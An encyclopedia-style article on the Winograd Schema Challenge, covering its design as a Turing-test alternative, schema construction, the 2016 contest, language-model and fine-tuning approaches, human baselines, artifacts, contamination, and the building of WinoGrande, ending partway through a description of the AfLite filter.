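# The Winograd Schema Challenge: a proposed replacement for the Turing test and how it was defeated

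## What is a Winograd schema, and why was it meant to replace the Turing test?

The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed as a replacement for the Turing test, tests whether a computer program understands ordinary English. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis of New York University and the AI researcher Leora Morgenstern. Each question is a short text containing an ambiguous pronoun, and the program has to pick which of two people or things the pronoun refers to. People do this task, called pronoun resolution, without noticing, and Levesque and his co-authors thought a program could match them only if it had the same kind of everyday knowledge. By 2019 programs could answer about 90% of the questions. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues declared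 the test beaten but the problem of common sense unsolved.

### The trouble with the Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine pretending to be a person, and has to decide which is the machine. If interrogators cannot tell, the machine has done something we would ordinarily take as a sign of thought. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many rounds it should have, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,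 there is still considerable debate about how to score it.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) agreed that behaviour is the right evidence of thinking and that typed English is a rich enough medium for it. They objected to free conversation as the format, and above all to making the machine pretend to be a person. A machine asked "How tall are you?" has to dodge the question or invent a body. They thought a machine should be able to show that it is thinking without such pretence.

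Open conversation also gives a program room to avoid questions. ELIZA, a program from 1966, played a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements into questions. Some people found it convincing, partly because such a therapist may say very little. Levesque and colleagues found the same evasiveness in transcripts from the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test with a prize. The programs produced many puns, quotations and emotional outbursts but rarely gave a straight answer, and the judges' five minutes were too short to get past the canned small talk. After the first competition, Shieber (1993) concluded in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Longer conversations would help, but grading would still be subjective because two judges can disagree about the same transcript.

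Two years after the 2012 paper, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, attributed this to its skill at shallow conversation. Better evidence that the test rewards deception came much later, in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator talked to a person and a program side by side. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions described a persona, an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when they did not. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA (23%). GPT-4.5 surely understands more than a chatbot from the 1960s, so a large part of what the game measured was the persona. But 23% is well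 below the 50% that guessing would produce, which suggests that judges are harder to fool than the stories about ELIZA imply when they have a real person to compare.

Levesque and colleagues wanted a test that covered a broad range of English sentences, that native speakers would pass easily, that needed no expert judges, and that would still count as evidence of thinking. They looked at two existing candidates. One was the captcha, the distorted string of digits that a website shows to keep out automated visitors. It separated people from programs very well at the time, but they could imagine a classifier that had learned from an enormous database of distorted digits and did as well as people, and nobody would want to call that thinking. The task is too narrow to support a general conclusion. (One could worry about pronouns on the same grounds, and some colleagues soon did.)

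They preferred the other candidate, recognizing textual entailment, in which a program sees two sentences and has to say whether the first entails the second. For example, "Time Warner is the world's largest media and internet company" does not entail "Time Warner is the world's largest company", and a program can't avoid the question by joking. However, the organisers used "entails" loosely, telling participants to answer yes if a typical reader would infer that the second sentence is most likely true. Anyone who reads that the police have recovered Edvard Munch's painting "The Scream" will infer that the painting was worth more than $1,000, but the report does not strictly entail it. Many of the questions were also easy in practice. One required only knowing that if at least 35 people had died, at least 30 had.

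### Winograd's sentence and the trophy

The replacement they settled on, which requires no judgement about entailment, is modelled on a sentence that Terry Winograd, then an AI researcher at MIT, published in 1972 in *Understanding Natural Language*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Winograd then replaced "feared" with "advocated".

"They" refers to the councilmen in the "feared" version and the demonstrators in the "advocated" version, although the grammar is the same. Readers can tell because they know that a council that fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, and that a group that advocates violence gives the council a reason to refuse. In an earlier version of the sentence, women asked for the permit. According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, Winograd's point was that a translator into French would have to decide who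 "they" referred to, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they".

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the change reverses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The two are called twin sentences, and the word that differs is called the special word. The standard example, from Levesque, is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" could refer to either object. But if size keeps one thing from fitting inside another, either the thing going in is too big or the container is too small, so "it" must be the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", the same knowledge implies that "it" is the suitcase.

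The special words don't have to be opposites, and the knowledge required doesn't have to be about space. In one schema, Paul tried to call George but he wasn't "successful" or "available"; "he" is Paul with the first word and George with the second. In another, Bob pays for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. "He" is Bob if the special word is "hurt" and Charlie if it is "ungrateful". To work this out, a reader needs to know what people feel they owe each other and that college is expensive. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this schema might not work in a country where college is nearly free. Levesque and colleagues saw the range of schemas as an advantage, since researchers could begin with questions for ten-year-olds, like the trophy schema, and work up to the councilmen schema, which they rated as university level.

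### What makes a schema valid

Kocijan and colleagues break the definition into six conditions:

1. The twins are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The natural readings of the twins give the pronoun different referents.
4. Selectional restrictions, which are limits on the nouns that a word can sensibly describe, do not settle the answer.
5. Simple counts of words occurring together in text do not settle it either. Levesque's term for this was "Google-proof".
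6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

A schema can fail by being too obvious. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the replacement for "pregnant", a reader can tell what "they" refers to without the rest of the sentence. Only the women can be pregnant, and a program could pick that up from how often "women" and "pregnant" appear near each other. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a milder case. A bus can go fast too, but racecars and speed are mentioned together so often that a program could answer from the association alone, so Levesque and colleagues changed the racecar to a delivery truck.

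"The Winograd Schema Challenge" used Google searches to check doubtful schemas for word associations that might give away the answer. In one schema, Joe's uncle still beats him at tennis even though "he" is 30 years older or, in the twin, 30 years younger. A search in 2011 gave 14.5 million results for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger", a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The paper kept the schema because "older" was by itself nearly four times as common as "younger". It also warned that such counts are notoriously unreliable, which makes this a rather weak check on an important condition.

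A schema can also fail because its answer is not obvious enough. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition", the winner is clearly Bill. Changing "jealous" to "pleased" is meant to make Frank the winner, but Frank might be pleased for Bill, so the second version has no definite answer. The repaired schema makes Bill a longtime rival and has Frank feel either vindicated or crushed. An answer can be obvious without being logically certain. Councillors in a bizarre town could advocate violence, but Levesque and colleagues argue that this possibility would not trouble an ordinary reader.

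To measure how often people choose the intended answer, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, gave 89 new schemas to small groups of readers, with each group seeing one twin from every pair. Readers chose the intended answer 92% of the time on one set and 93% on the other. Fewer than half chose it on three of the 178 sentences. In an earlier experiment by David Bender, 403 online workers chose the intended answer 92.1% of the time. These results fell short of the 2012 paper's prediction that people would score close to 100%. Many of the readers in the 2016 test were not native speakers, which may account for part of the gap, but even writers who knew exactly what they were trying to write sometimes produced sentences that others read the other way.

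### Why the sentences come in pairs

The examiner picks one sentence at random from each schema's pair and turns it into a question with two possible answers, so the program is never given both sentences. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, calls the format a "crutch" for the person who writes the test.

Suppose a program uses a rule that ignores the special word, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun or always choosing the subject of the sentence. The twins are identical apart from the special word, so the rule gives the same answer to both. Their correct answers are opposite, so the rule is right on exactly one of them. Since the examiner chooses between the twins by tossing a coin, the rule has a ½ chance of being right. This holds for every rule that ignores the special word, however elaborate, so over a whole test any such rule is expected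 to score the same as guessing.

Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of 50 questions, which would take a person about 25 minutes. The chance of getting 45 or more right by guessing is about two in a billion, because only 2,369,936 of the 2⁵⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers have five or fewer wrong.

The argument covers only rules that ignore the special word. It doesn't apply to a program that matches the special word against the two candidates, which would get both twins of the pregnant/carcinogenic schema right. Selectional restrictions and word counts work this way, so they need separate conditions. Those conditions depend on the schema writer's judgement, whereas the 50% result follows from the format. Using names as the candidates helps a little, because no property of Joan or Susan gives a clue. But the way the special word combines with the rest of the sentence can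 still give away the answer. Such an unintended pattern was later called a dataset artifact. The 2012 paper also assumes, in passing, that nobody has posted the answers on the web. A real test would have to use hidden schemas to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text.

### Writing the collection

Davis wrote most of the schemas. Levesque's 2011 paper had eighteen. Davis added 89 in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month at a rate of three an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more". The linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested another four, and later contributions brought the published collection to 150 schemas. The stricter machine-readable version has 285 sentences. Most researchers report scores on the first 273, a set known as WSC273.

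The 2012 paper estimated that writing about 100 examples would take one or two weeks, which is close to Davis's rate, but its assumption that large numbers would follow was wrong. A schema has to satisfy all the conditions at once, and English adds others that nobody has fully described. Kocijan and colleagues show that a small change can break the trophy sentence. If the sentence gives the trophy's awkward shape as the first reason for the bad fit and then adds "and it is too small", readers can hardly take "it" to mean the suitcase, even though grammar permits that reading and common sense demands it. Winograd's own sentence breaks just as easily. When it is put in the passive, so that it begins with the demonstrators, readers generally decide that the demonstrators feared violence.

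Davis's *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas* lists attempts to write schemas that didn't work. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", where changing "foolish" to "worthless" was meant to make "them" refer to the books instead of the mistakes. It looked promising until Davis noticed how common the phrase "foolish mistakes" is. In another, about taking a flower pot out to a garage, "full of tools" was meant to describe the garage. That example was in the collection for a while before readers objected that the flower pot could be full of tools too.

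So the collection stayed under 300 sentences, and other researchers complained that it was too small. Trichelair and colleagues calculated in 2018 that if ten programs guessed at random, there was more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them would score above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the test was meant to tell a score of 50% from one of 95%, and that 100 questions are plenty for that. I think both are right, because a small test is enough to identify a program that has solved the problem but is a poor way to rank programs that have barely started. The organisers of the only contest, held in 2016, reduced their work by opening with pronoun disambiguation problems, which are ambiguous pronouns from existing text that have no twin. These are much easier to find, but without a twin there is no guarantee that a program can't solve them from sentence structure alone.

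### What passing would have shown

In their 2012 paper, Levesque and colleagues first state the strong claim that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is, with very high probability, thinking in the full sense in which people think. They then step back from it because defending it would draw them into the philosophical dispute that Turing had tried to avoid. They claim instead that such a program is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people, which leaves open whether the program really thinks.

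Levesque and colleagues thought a program was most likely to succeed using an approach that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had outlined in 1959. His approach was to write down knowledge about the world in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They hoped the challenge would encourage more work of this kind, but they did not require it, writing "so be it" if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better.

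A few paragraphs later they add that systems which use statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". This is hard to reconcile with a claim about behaviour, since a score does not show how a program produced it. The remarks are compatible if the neutral one is about using statistics to acquire knowledge and the other is about using statistics instead of knowledge. But applying that distinction to an actual program would require some way, other than the test, to find out what knowledge the program has.

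In 2015, Davis was more relaxed about the possibility of a program succeeding by purely statistical means. He thought such a success was extremely unlikely and would disappoint him, but would still deserve the prize. If statistics were enough to resolve pronouns, he was ready to believe they were enough for intelligence generally. He treated pronoun resolution as a proxy for a larger ability that is harder to measure.

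The authors had guarded against crude statistics, mainly the number of results that Google returned for a phrase. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to assign probabilities to words in context, eventually mattered more. Developers can adapt a language model by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, such as pronoun questions. A language model takes in the whole sentence, including the special word, so the 50% argument does not apply to it.

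## How did programs go from guessing to near-human scores?

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference, before anyone had tried pre-trained language models on the questions. The software company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% in each of two rounds and came within 5% of human performance. The first round consisted of 60 pronoun disambiguation problems, and the second would have used real Winograd schemas. No program came near the 90% needed to advance, so the organisers never held the second.

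The organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2017), lists six systems from four teams, including three from Quan Liu's team at the University of Science and Technology of China. The best score on the day was 48%, or 29 out of 60. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had disrupted Liu's programs, and two of them reached 58% on corrected files, the figure later papers usually quote.

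Guessing would have scored less than 50%, because some of the problems had three or more candidate answers. Davis and colleagues put it at 44% for the pool of 108 problems they had tested on people to prepare for the contest. At that rate, a guesser would get about 26 of the 60 right. Liu's best programs got 35 on the corrected files, and the weakest entry got 19. The contest never ran a second time. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the contest's website, the organisers offered it again in 2018, and Nuance later withdrew the prize.

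### Writing the knowledge down

Most of the other contestants used written-down knowledge and rules for reasoning with it, the approach that Levesque and his co-authors had hoped to encourage. Kocijan and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that these programs contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published. They did no better than chance on new examples.

Some published scores from this period are much higher, but many of them come from questions the researchers picked themselves. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz et al., 2020) gives several cases. A 2015 system scored 69% on 71 sentences that involved the kinds of reasoning it could handle, but the same approach scored 50% when another team tried it on 92 different sentences. Liu's team reported 70% on 70 schemas about cause and effect, while their contest method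 scored 52.8% on all of WSC273.

*Using Answer Set Programming for Commonsense Reasoning in the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Sharma, 2019) gives the clearest account of why the knowledge-based systems struggled. Sharma's program turns a sentence into a graph, with words as points and the relations between them as links. It also needs a piece of knowledge in the same form. For "The man could not lift his son because he was so weak", the knowledge is that if X cannot lift someone because Y is weak, X and Y are the same person. The program then tries to lay the knowledge graph over the sentence graph so that the words match. X matches "the man" and Y matches "he", so the program concludes that "he" is the man.

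Sharma judged that knowledge of this form could settle 240 of 291 problems (82%), prepared the graphs for those 240 by hand, and found that the program answered all of them correctly. (The 2022 survey divides by 285 instead and gets 84.2%.) Of the other 51 problems, 26 needed several pieces of knowledge and 25 needed a comparison of likelihoods. In one of those 25, "they" end up looking like dogs in a painting of shepherds with sheep. To work out what "they" refers to, the reader has to know that a sheep is more likely than a shepherd to look like a dog.

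The score fell to 200 when a parser, a program that analyses grammar, built the graphs from the sentences and from knowledge that a person had written in English. It fell to 120, or 41% of the 291, when the program also had to find the knowledge with a search engine. The survey attributes the drop below 50% to the parser, but by Sharma's own figures the score fell by 40 with the parser and by another 80 with the search for knowledge. Sharma had only limited access to a search engine, so a better-funded attempt might have scored higher. The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because the statement about X and Y is almost the original sentence with the pronoun resolved. Whoever writes that statement has mostly solved the problem for the program.

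Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues (2018) automated that part in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* and tried to answer every question instead of a chosen subset. Their program splits the sentence into the clause that introduces the two candidates and the clause that contains the pronoun. It then searches the web for the two events together, such as "doesn't fit into" and "is too large", and leaves out pages that mention "Winograd" or the first candidate so that it doesn't find the schema itself. Among the results, it looks for sentences that are easier to resolve than the original. For the schema in which Paul tries to call George, one such sentence is "He tried to call her but she wasn't available". The genders show that the unavailable person is the one being called, which counts as evidence for George. This method scored 57.1% on WSC273, which the survey calls the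 first better-than-chance result on the full set.

### Scoring sentences with a language model

Emami and colleagues thought there was too much common sense to store in advance, whether in a database or in the neural networks of the time. But Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, had already got a higher score from neural networks that did no searching when they answered. The two researchers, who worked at Google Brain, used language models to decide which reading of a sentence was more probable. Their method has three steps:

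1. Replace the pronoun with each candidate, which gives one sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" and another ending "because the suitcase is too big".
2. For each sentence, take the probability that the model assigns to every word given the words before it, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities.
3. Choose the candidate whose sentence has the higher total.

Adding logarithms ranks the sentences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. If the sentence is w₁, …, wₙ, the pronoun is at position k and the candidate is c, the total is the full score:

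Full(c) = log P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c, wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ)

Trinh and Le also tried a partial score, which counts only the words after the candidate:

Partial(c) = log P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c)

The words before the pronoun are the same in both sentences, so they contribute the same amount to both full scores. The two methods can therefore disagree only because full scoring also counts the probability of the candidate itself, which matters when one candidate is a rare word. "Trophy" is rarer than "suitcase", and Trinh and Le found that this could be enough to make a model choose the suitcase. The numbers below are invented to show how.

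| Invented probability of each word | Trophy | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate, after "because the" | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "too" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "big" | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| **Partial score** (last three words) | **−3.91** | **−4.83** |
| **Full score** (leaving out the shared opening) | **−8.52** | **−8.05** |

Partial scoring correctly picks the trophy, while full scoring picks the suitcase. In the twin sentence, "small" replaces "big". If "small" has a probability of 0.05 after "trophy" and 0.15 after "suitcase", both methods correctly pick the suitcase. Full scoring has then given the same answer to both twins and got exactly one right, as would a rule that ignores the special word.

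In the experiments, partial scoring helped less than this example might suggest. One model that Trinh and Le trained on books scored 56.4% on WSC273 with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring, and another scored 51.3% either way. Full scoring did better on the 60 contest problems, which Trinh and Le attributed to the small number of questions. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) repeated the comparison on WSC273 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and got 59% with partial scoring and 53% with full scoring.

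Trinh and Le's best result on WSC273, 63.7%, came from combining 14 models. Ten of these, trained on four general collections of text, had scored 61.5% together. Trinh and Le trained the other four on a new collection, built from the web pages whose wording overlapped most with the test questions. They chose the pages without using the answers, but the test was still far from unseen because its questions had determined the training text. The best single model trained on the new collection scored 62.6%, higher than the combination of the ten earlier models.

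They also argued that their models had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", because the special word was often among the words that most influenced the answer. It ranked in the top two in 115 of the 178 questions the models answered correctly. This is weak evidence. In the trophy sentence, only three words follow the candidate, so two words picked at random would include "big" two times out of three. And any program that gets both twin sentences right must be responding to the special word, whether or not it has commonsense knowledge.

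OpenAI was still using this method in 2019, when it applied it to GPT-2 and got 70.7% on WSC273 without training the model on pronoun questions. That is well above the 59% in the 2021 comparison. GPT-2 came in several sizes, and the two scores may come from different ones.

### Practice on pronoun questions

The next gains came from fine-tuning. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, hid the pronoun and had BERT compute the probability of each candidate in its place. They then adjusted the model on practice questions to reduce this penalty:

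L = −log P(right) + α · max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β)

The first term shrinks as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second drops to zero once the right candidate is about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one, with β set to 0.2.

Most of the useful training questions came from an easier collection that undergraduates had written for a 2012 study. Word association is enough to answer some of them, such as whether lions or zebras are "predators". Kocijan and colleagues removed six questions that also appeared in WSC273 and trained BERT on the remaining 1,316, which raised its score on WSC273 from 61.9% to 71.4%. They also generated 2.4 million practice sentences from Wikipedia by automatically hiding the second occurrence of a repeated noun. Training on these alone did not change the score, but training on them before the students' questions raised it to 72.5%, three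 more correct answers than with the students' questions alone.

Twins were useful for training models as well as testing them. When Kocijan and colleagues trained a model on half of the students' questions, it scored 70.3% if they kept the pairs together and 66.3% if they kept only one sentence from each pair. This is probably because a model can't learn to answer both twins without using the word that differs.

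*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger practice set, also called WinoGrande, of about 44,000 questions written by online workers. The model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text. The results show the effects of the model and the practice questions separately. After practice on the students' questions, RoBERTa scored 83.1%, about 11 points more than BERT after similar practice. Practice on WinoGrande instead raised the score by another seven points, to 90.1%.

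| Program | Practice on pronoun questions | Score on WSC273 | Sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (Emami and colleagues) | None | 57.1% | 156 |
| 14 language models (Trinh and Le) | None | 63.7% | 174 |
| GPT-2 | None | 70.7% | 193 |
| BERT | None | 61.9% | 169 |
| BERT | Students' questions and Wikipedia sentences | 72.5% | 198 |
| RoBERTa | Students' questions | 83.1% | 227 |
| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% | 246 |
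| GPT-3 | None | 88.3% | 241 |

GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020, came within five sentences of RoBERTa's score without any fine-tuning. Practice had helped the smaller models a great deal, but a large enough model could do almost as well without it. (How much of either score came from dataset artifacts or contamination is a separate question.)

### The same problem in another format

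A model's score also depended on how researchers posed the question. WNLI, one of nine tasks in GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, turns Winograd schemas into questions about whether one sentence entails another. For example, a model must decide whether the sentence about the councilmen entails "The demonstrators feared violence". Always giving the most common answer scores 65.1% on the WNLI test questions. No model, including systems built on BERT, had beaten that score until May 2019.

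Kocijan and colleagues turned the questions back into pronoun problems. The statement repeats part of the sentence with the pronoun replaced, so a program can line up the two to find the pronoun and one candidate. The other nouns in the sentence become the remaining candidates, and the program answers "true" if the candidate in the statement is the most probable. Their fine-tuned BERT scored 74.7% this way.

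The conversion was not enough by itself, since BERT without fine-tuning got only 65.8%. But it let the model benefit from fine-tuning on pronoun examples. Other researchers adopted the conversion, and within the year Google's T5 model had reached 94.5%, close to the human score of about 96%. The sentences require the same knowledge in either format, so the earlier failures were poor evidence that the models lacked it. The later successes were also partly due to the researchers, who had specified that the question was about a pronoun and supplied the possible answers.

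### What counts as a human score

Whether 90.1% is "near-human" depends on which of three human scores for the original collection one uses. David Bender's online workers averaged 92.1%. Sakaguchi and colleagues report 96.5%, but they asked three workers each question and took the majority answer. Rachel Rudinger and colleagues give 86.5% in a footnote to a 2018 paper on gender bias. The footnote doesn't describe how they measured it, as Kocijan and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey.

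The first two figures can be reconciled because one is for individuals and the other is for the majority vote of a three-person panel. If each person is right with probability p and people make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. People who are right 92.1% of the time would therefore score 98.2% as a panel, and people who are right only 89% of the time would score about 96.5%. The actual panel did a little worse than Bender's average would predict, probably because mistakes are not independent and several people get the same badly written sentence wrong.

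RoBERTa answered 246 of the 273 sentences correctly, 17 fewer than the panel and about five fewer than Bender's average would give. The gap of five is too small to mean much on a test of this size. In the tests that Davis and colleagues ran before the 2016 contest, individual readers scored from 84% to 100% on Winograd schemas, and Davis and colleagues concluded that 90% was a conservative threshold for "near human" ability. RoBERTa scored just above that threshold, but the threshold was meant for hidden questions and RoBERTa was tested on published ones.

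"Human-level" on WSC273 can therefore mean that a program agrees with the people who wrote the schemas about as often as a single online worker does. By 2020, RoBERTa did and GPT-3 nearly did. Neither matched the panel, whose score better indicates how many of the sentences have an answer that readers can agree on. Both programs scored above the 86.5% human figure, but no method was given for that figure, so it doesn't support the claim that they were better than people.

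## Were the high scores due to shortcuts, and did WinoGrande remove them?

Shortcuts explain some of the 90.1% that RoBERTa scored on WSC273, but probably not most of it. The easiest shortcuts to spot are word associations, which the Google-proof condition should have kept out. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked annotators to look for them and found 37 sentences, 13.5% of the set, that a program could answer by association. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can answer without working out what happened.

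These 37 sentences explain little of a 90% score. A program that got all of them right and guessed on the other 236 would score 57% on average. To match RoBERTa's 246 correct answers, it would need to get 209 of those 236 right, or 89%. Association mattered more for weaker models such as GPT-2, which got 34 of the 37 right (92%) but only 155 of the other 236 (66%).

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two candidates in the 131 sentences where this made sense. If Emma and Janie trade places in a sentence about passing a ball, the right answer changes too, so a program that relies on the sentence's meaning should always change its answer. GPT-2 did so 63% of the time, and the 14 language models that Trinh and Le had combined did so only 44%. The combined models' score on these sentences fell from 63% to 53% after the swap, which suggests that much of their small advantage over guessing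 came from accidental biases toward particular names or nouns.

### What a model can answer from part of a sentence

Annotators can only find the associations that people notice. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for others by removing parts of the sentences that a reader would need. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on 272 of the original sentences. In one version they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. A person could only guess, so a model that does better than chance is probably using dataset artifacts.

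They also changed the scoring, giving credit only when the model got both twins right.

| What the model was given | Single sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| (Random guessing) | 50% | 25% |

The model scored up to 15 points above guessing on the incomplete sentences and 40 points above on the full ones. WSC273 therefore contains artifacts, but the model gained a lot from reading the whole sentence. Removing the 37 associative sentences barely changed its score (89.5%). Elazar and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa slightly differently. Its pair scores on the incomplete sentences fell to 30% and 22%, while its pair score on full sentences rose to 81%. The model apparently did not need most of those artifacts to do well.

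The fall from 90% to 79% looks worse than it is, because pair scoring lowers almost any score. A model that answers 180 of 200 sentences correctly scores 90% on single sentences, but its pair score can be anywhere from 80%, if its 20 errors are in 20 different pairs, to 90%, if they are in ten.

RoBERTa made 28 errors, each in a different pair, so its pair score was the lowest its single-sentence score allowed. But it never got both sentences in a pair wrong, which a model that was often right by luck would sometimes have done. In 108 pairs it changed its answer correctly when the special word changed, and in the other 28 it gave the same answer twice.

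### Models without practice questions

Elazar and colleagues' deeper objection to fine-tuning was that training questions can teach the facts the test is supposed to check. In one of the original schemas, a ball crashes through a table because "it" is made of steel. A WinoGrande training question describes a steel property as harder than a wooden one, and a model could learn the relevant fact from it. They argued that common sense includes far too many facts to learn this way, so a model should have learned nearly all of them before fine-tuning.

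They therefore tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, without giving them any practice questions. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer and had each model choose the special word, such as "large" or "small" after "because the trophy is too". The best model, the largest ALBERT, got 57.6% of the original pairs right but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, less than guessing would give. Elazar and colleagues trusted the WinoGrande result more because WinoGrande contained fewer artifacts, and they concluded that all the models performed randomly.

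Their own figures don't support this. A guesser gets both twins wrong as often as it gets both right. ALBERT got both right in about 21% of WinoGrande pairs, and its score of 58.7% on single sentences implies that it got both wrong in only about 3%. In the remaining 76% it chose the same word for both twins. So ALBERT usually failed to tell the twins apart, but when it gave them different answers, it was right about six times out of seven. On the original schemas it never got both wrong.

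The effect of practice supports the same conclusion, at least for ALBERT. Its pair score on WinoGrande questions rose from 17% to 53% after 2,000 practice questions. Those questions could hardly have contained the facts needed to answer so many others. The practice more likely taught ALBERT how to use knowledge it already had, a possibility that Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. RoBERTa's results fit their account better, since it still scored 19% after 4,000 questions and needed about 10,000 to reach 52%.

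Kocijan and colleagues largely accept the criticism but reply that it applies to models trained on the task, not to later models that succeeded without such training. This isn't quite fair, because the paper they are answering did test models without practice questions, but those models were much smaller than GPT-3, which had nearly matched RoBERTa without fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues called GPT-3's results impressive but cautioned that its training text had included some of the questions.

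### Test questions in the training text

OpenAI had itself checked for overlap between the Winograd sentences and GPT-3's training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that 45% of the sentences shared long runs of words with the training text, and that GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the rest. When the researchers looked at the matches, they found 132 Winograd schemas in the training text, though in a different format from the one used for testing.

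Other collections of training text have the same problem. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and another team searched four large public collections for 82 sets of test questions. They found 58.2% of WSC273 in RedPajama and about 30% in each of the other three, but no WinoGrande test questions in any of the four. These figures are upper limits on exact copying, because the search counted a question if all its parts appeared anywhere in the same document and did not check whether the answer was there too.

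A copy of an ambiguous sentence is still ambiguous if the answer is missing. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) compared models' scores on test sentences that had a similar sentence in the training text with their scores on those that had none. BERT scored 79% on the 53 sentences with a match and 70% on the other 220. RoBERTa, which was trained on much more text, scored 91.7% on the 252 sentences with a match and 85.7% on the 21 without one, a difference of about one sentence in the smaller group. The advantage disappeared for the 29 sentences with the closest matches, almost all of which were exact copies.

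Looser matches seem to have been more useful. A model learns little from a sentence saying that a man couldn't lift his son because "he" was so heavy, since "he" could mean either of them. In "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy", "she" refers to Melissa, so the sentence shows that the heavy person is the one who can't be lifted. It is hard to call this cheating, because a model that applies that sentence to a new case has learned something about lifting. Contamination probably raised the scores on WSC273 a little, but neither OpenAI's check nor Emami and colleagues' comparison found an effect big enough to explain scores near 90%.

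### How WinoGrande was built

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a much larger test than the original, with fewer artifacts. They paid online workers $0.40 for each pair of twin sentences, with a blank in place of the pronoun. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, the researchers gave them random articles from the how-to website WikiHow and had them use a word from the article in both twins. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words.

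The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of the checkers chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words near the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 passed.

A checker can spot a giveaway in one question but not a pattern that runs through thousands. To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues designed a filter called AfLite, which has six steps:

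1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and use them to train a linear classifier, a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an answer from the total. Test it on the questions that it did not train on.
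4. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
5. For each question, calculate the share of these test predictions that were right. Among the questions with a share of at least 75%, remove the 500 with the highest shares.
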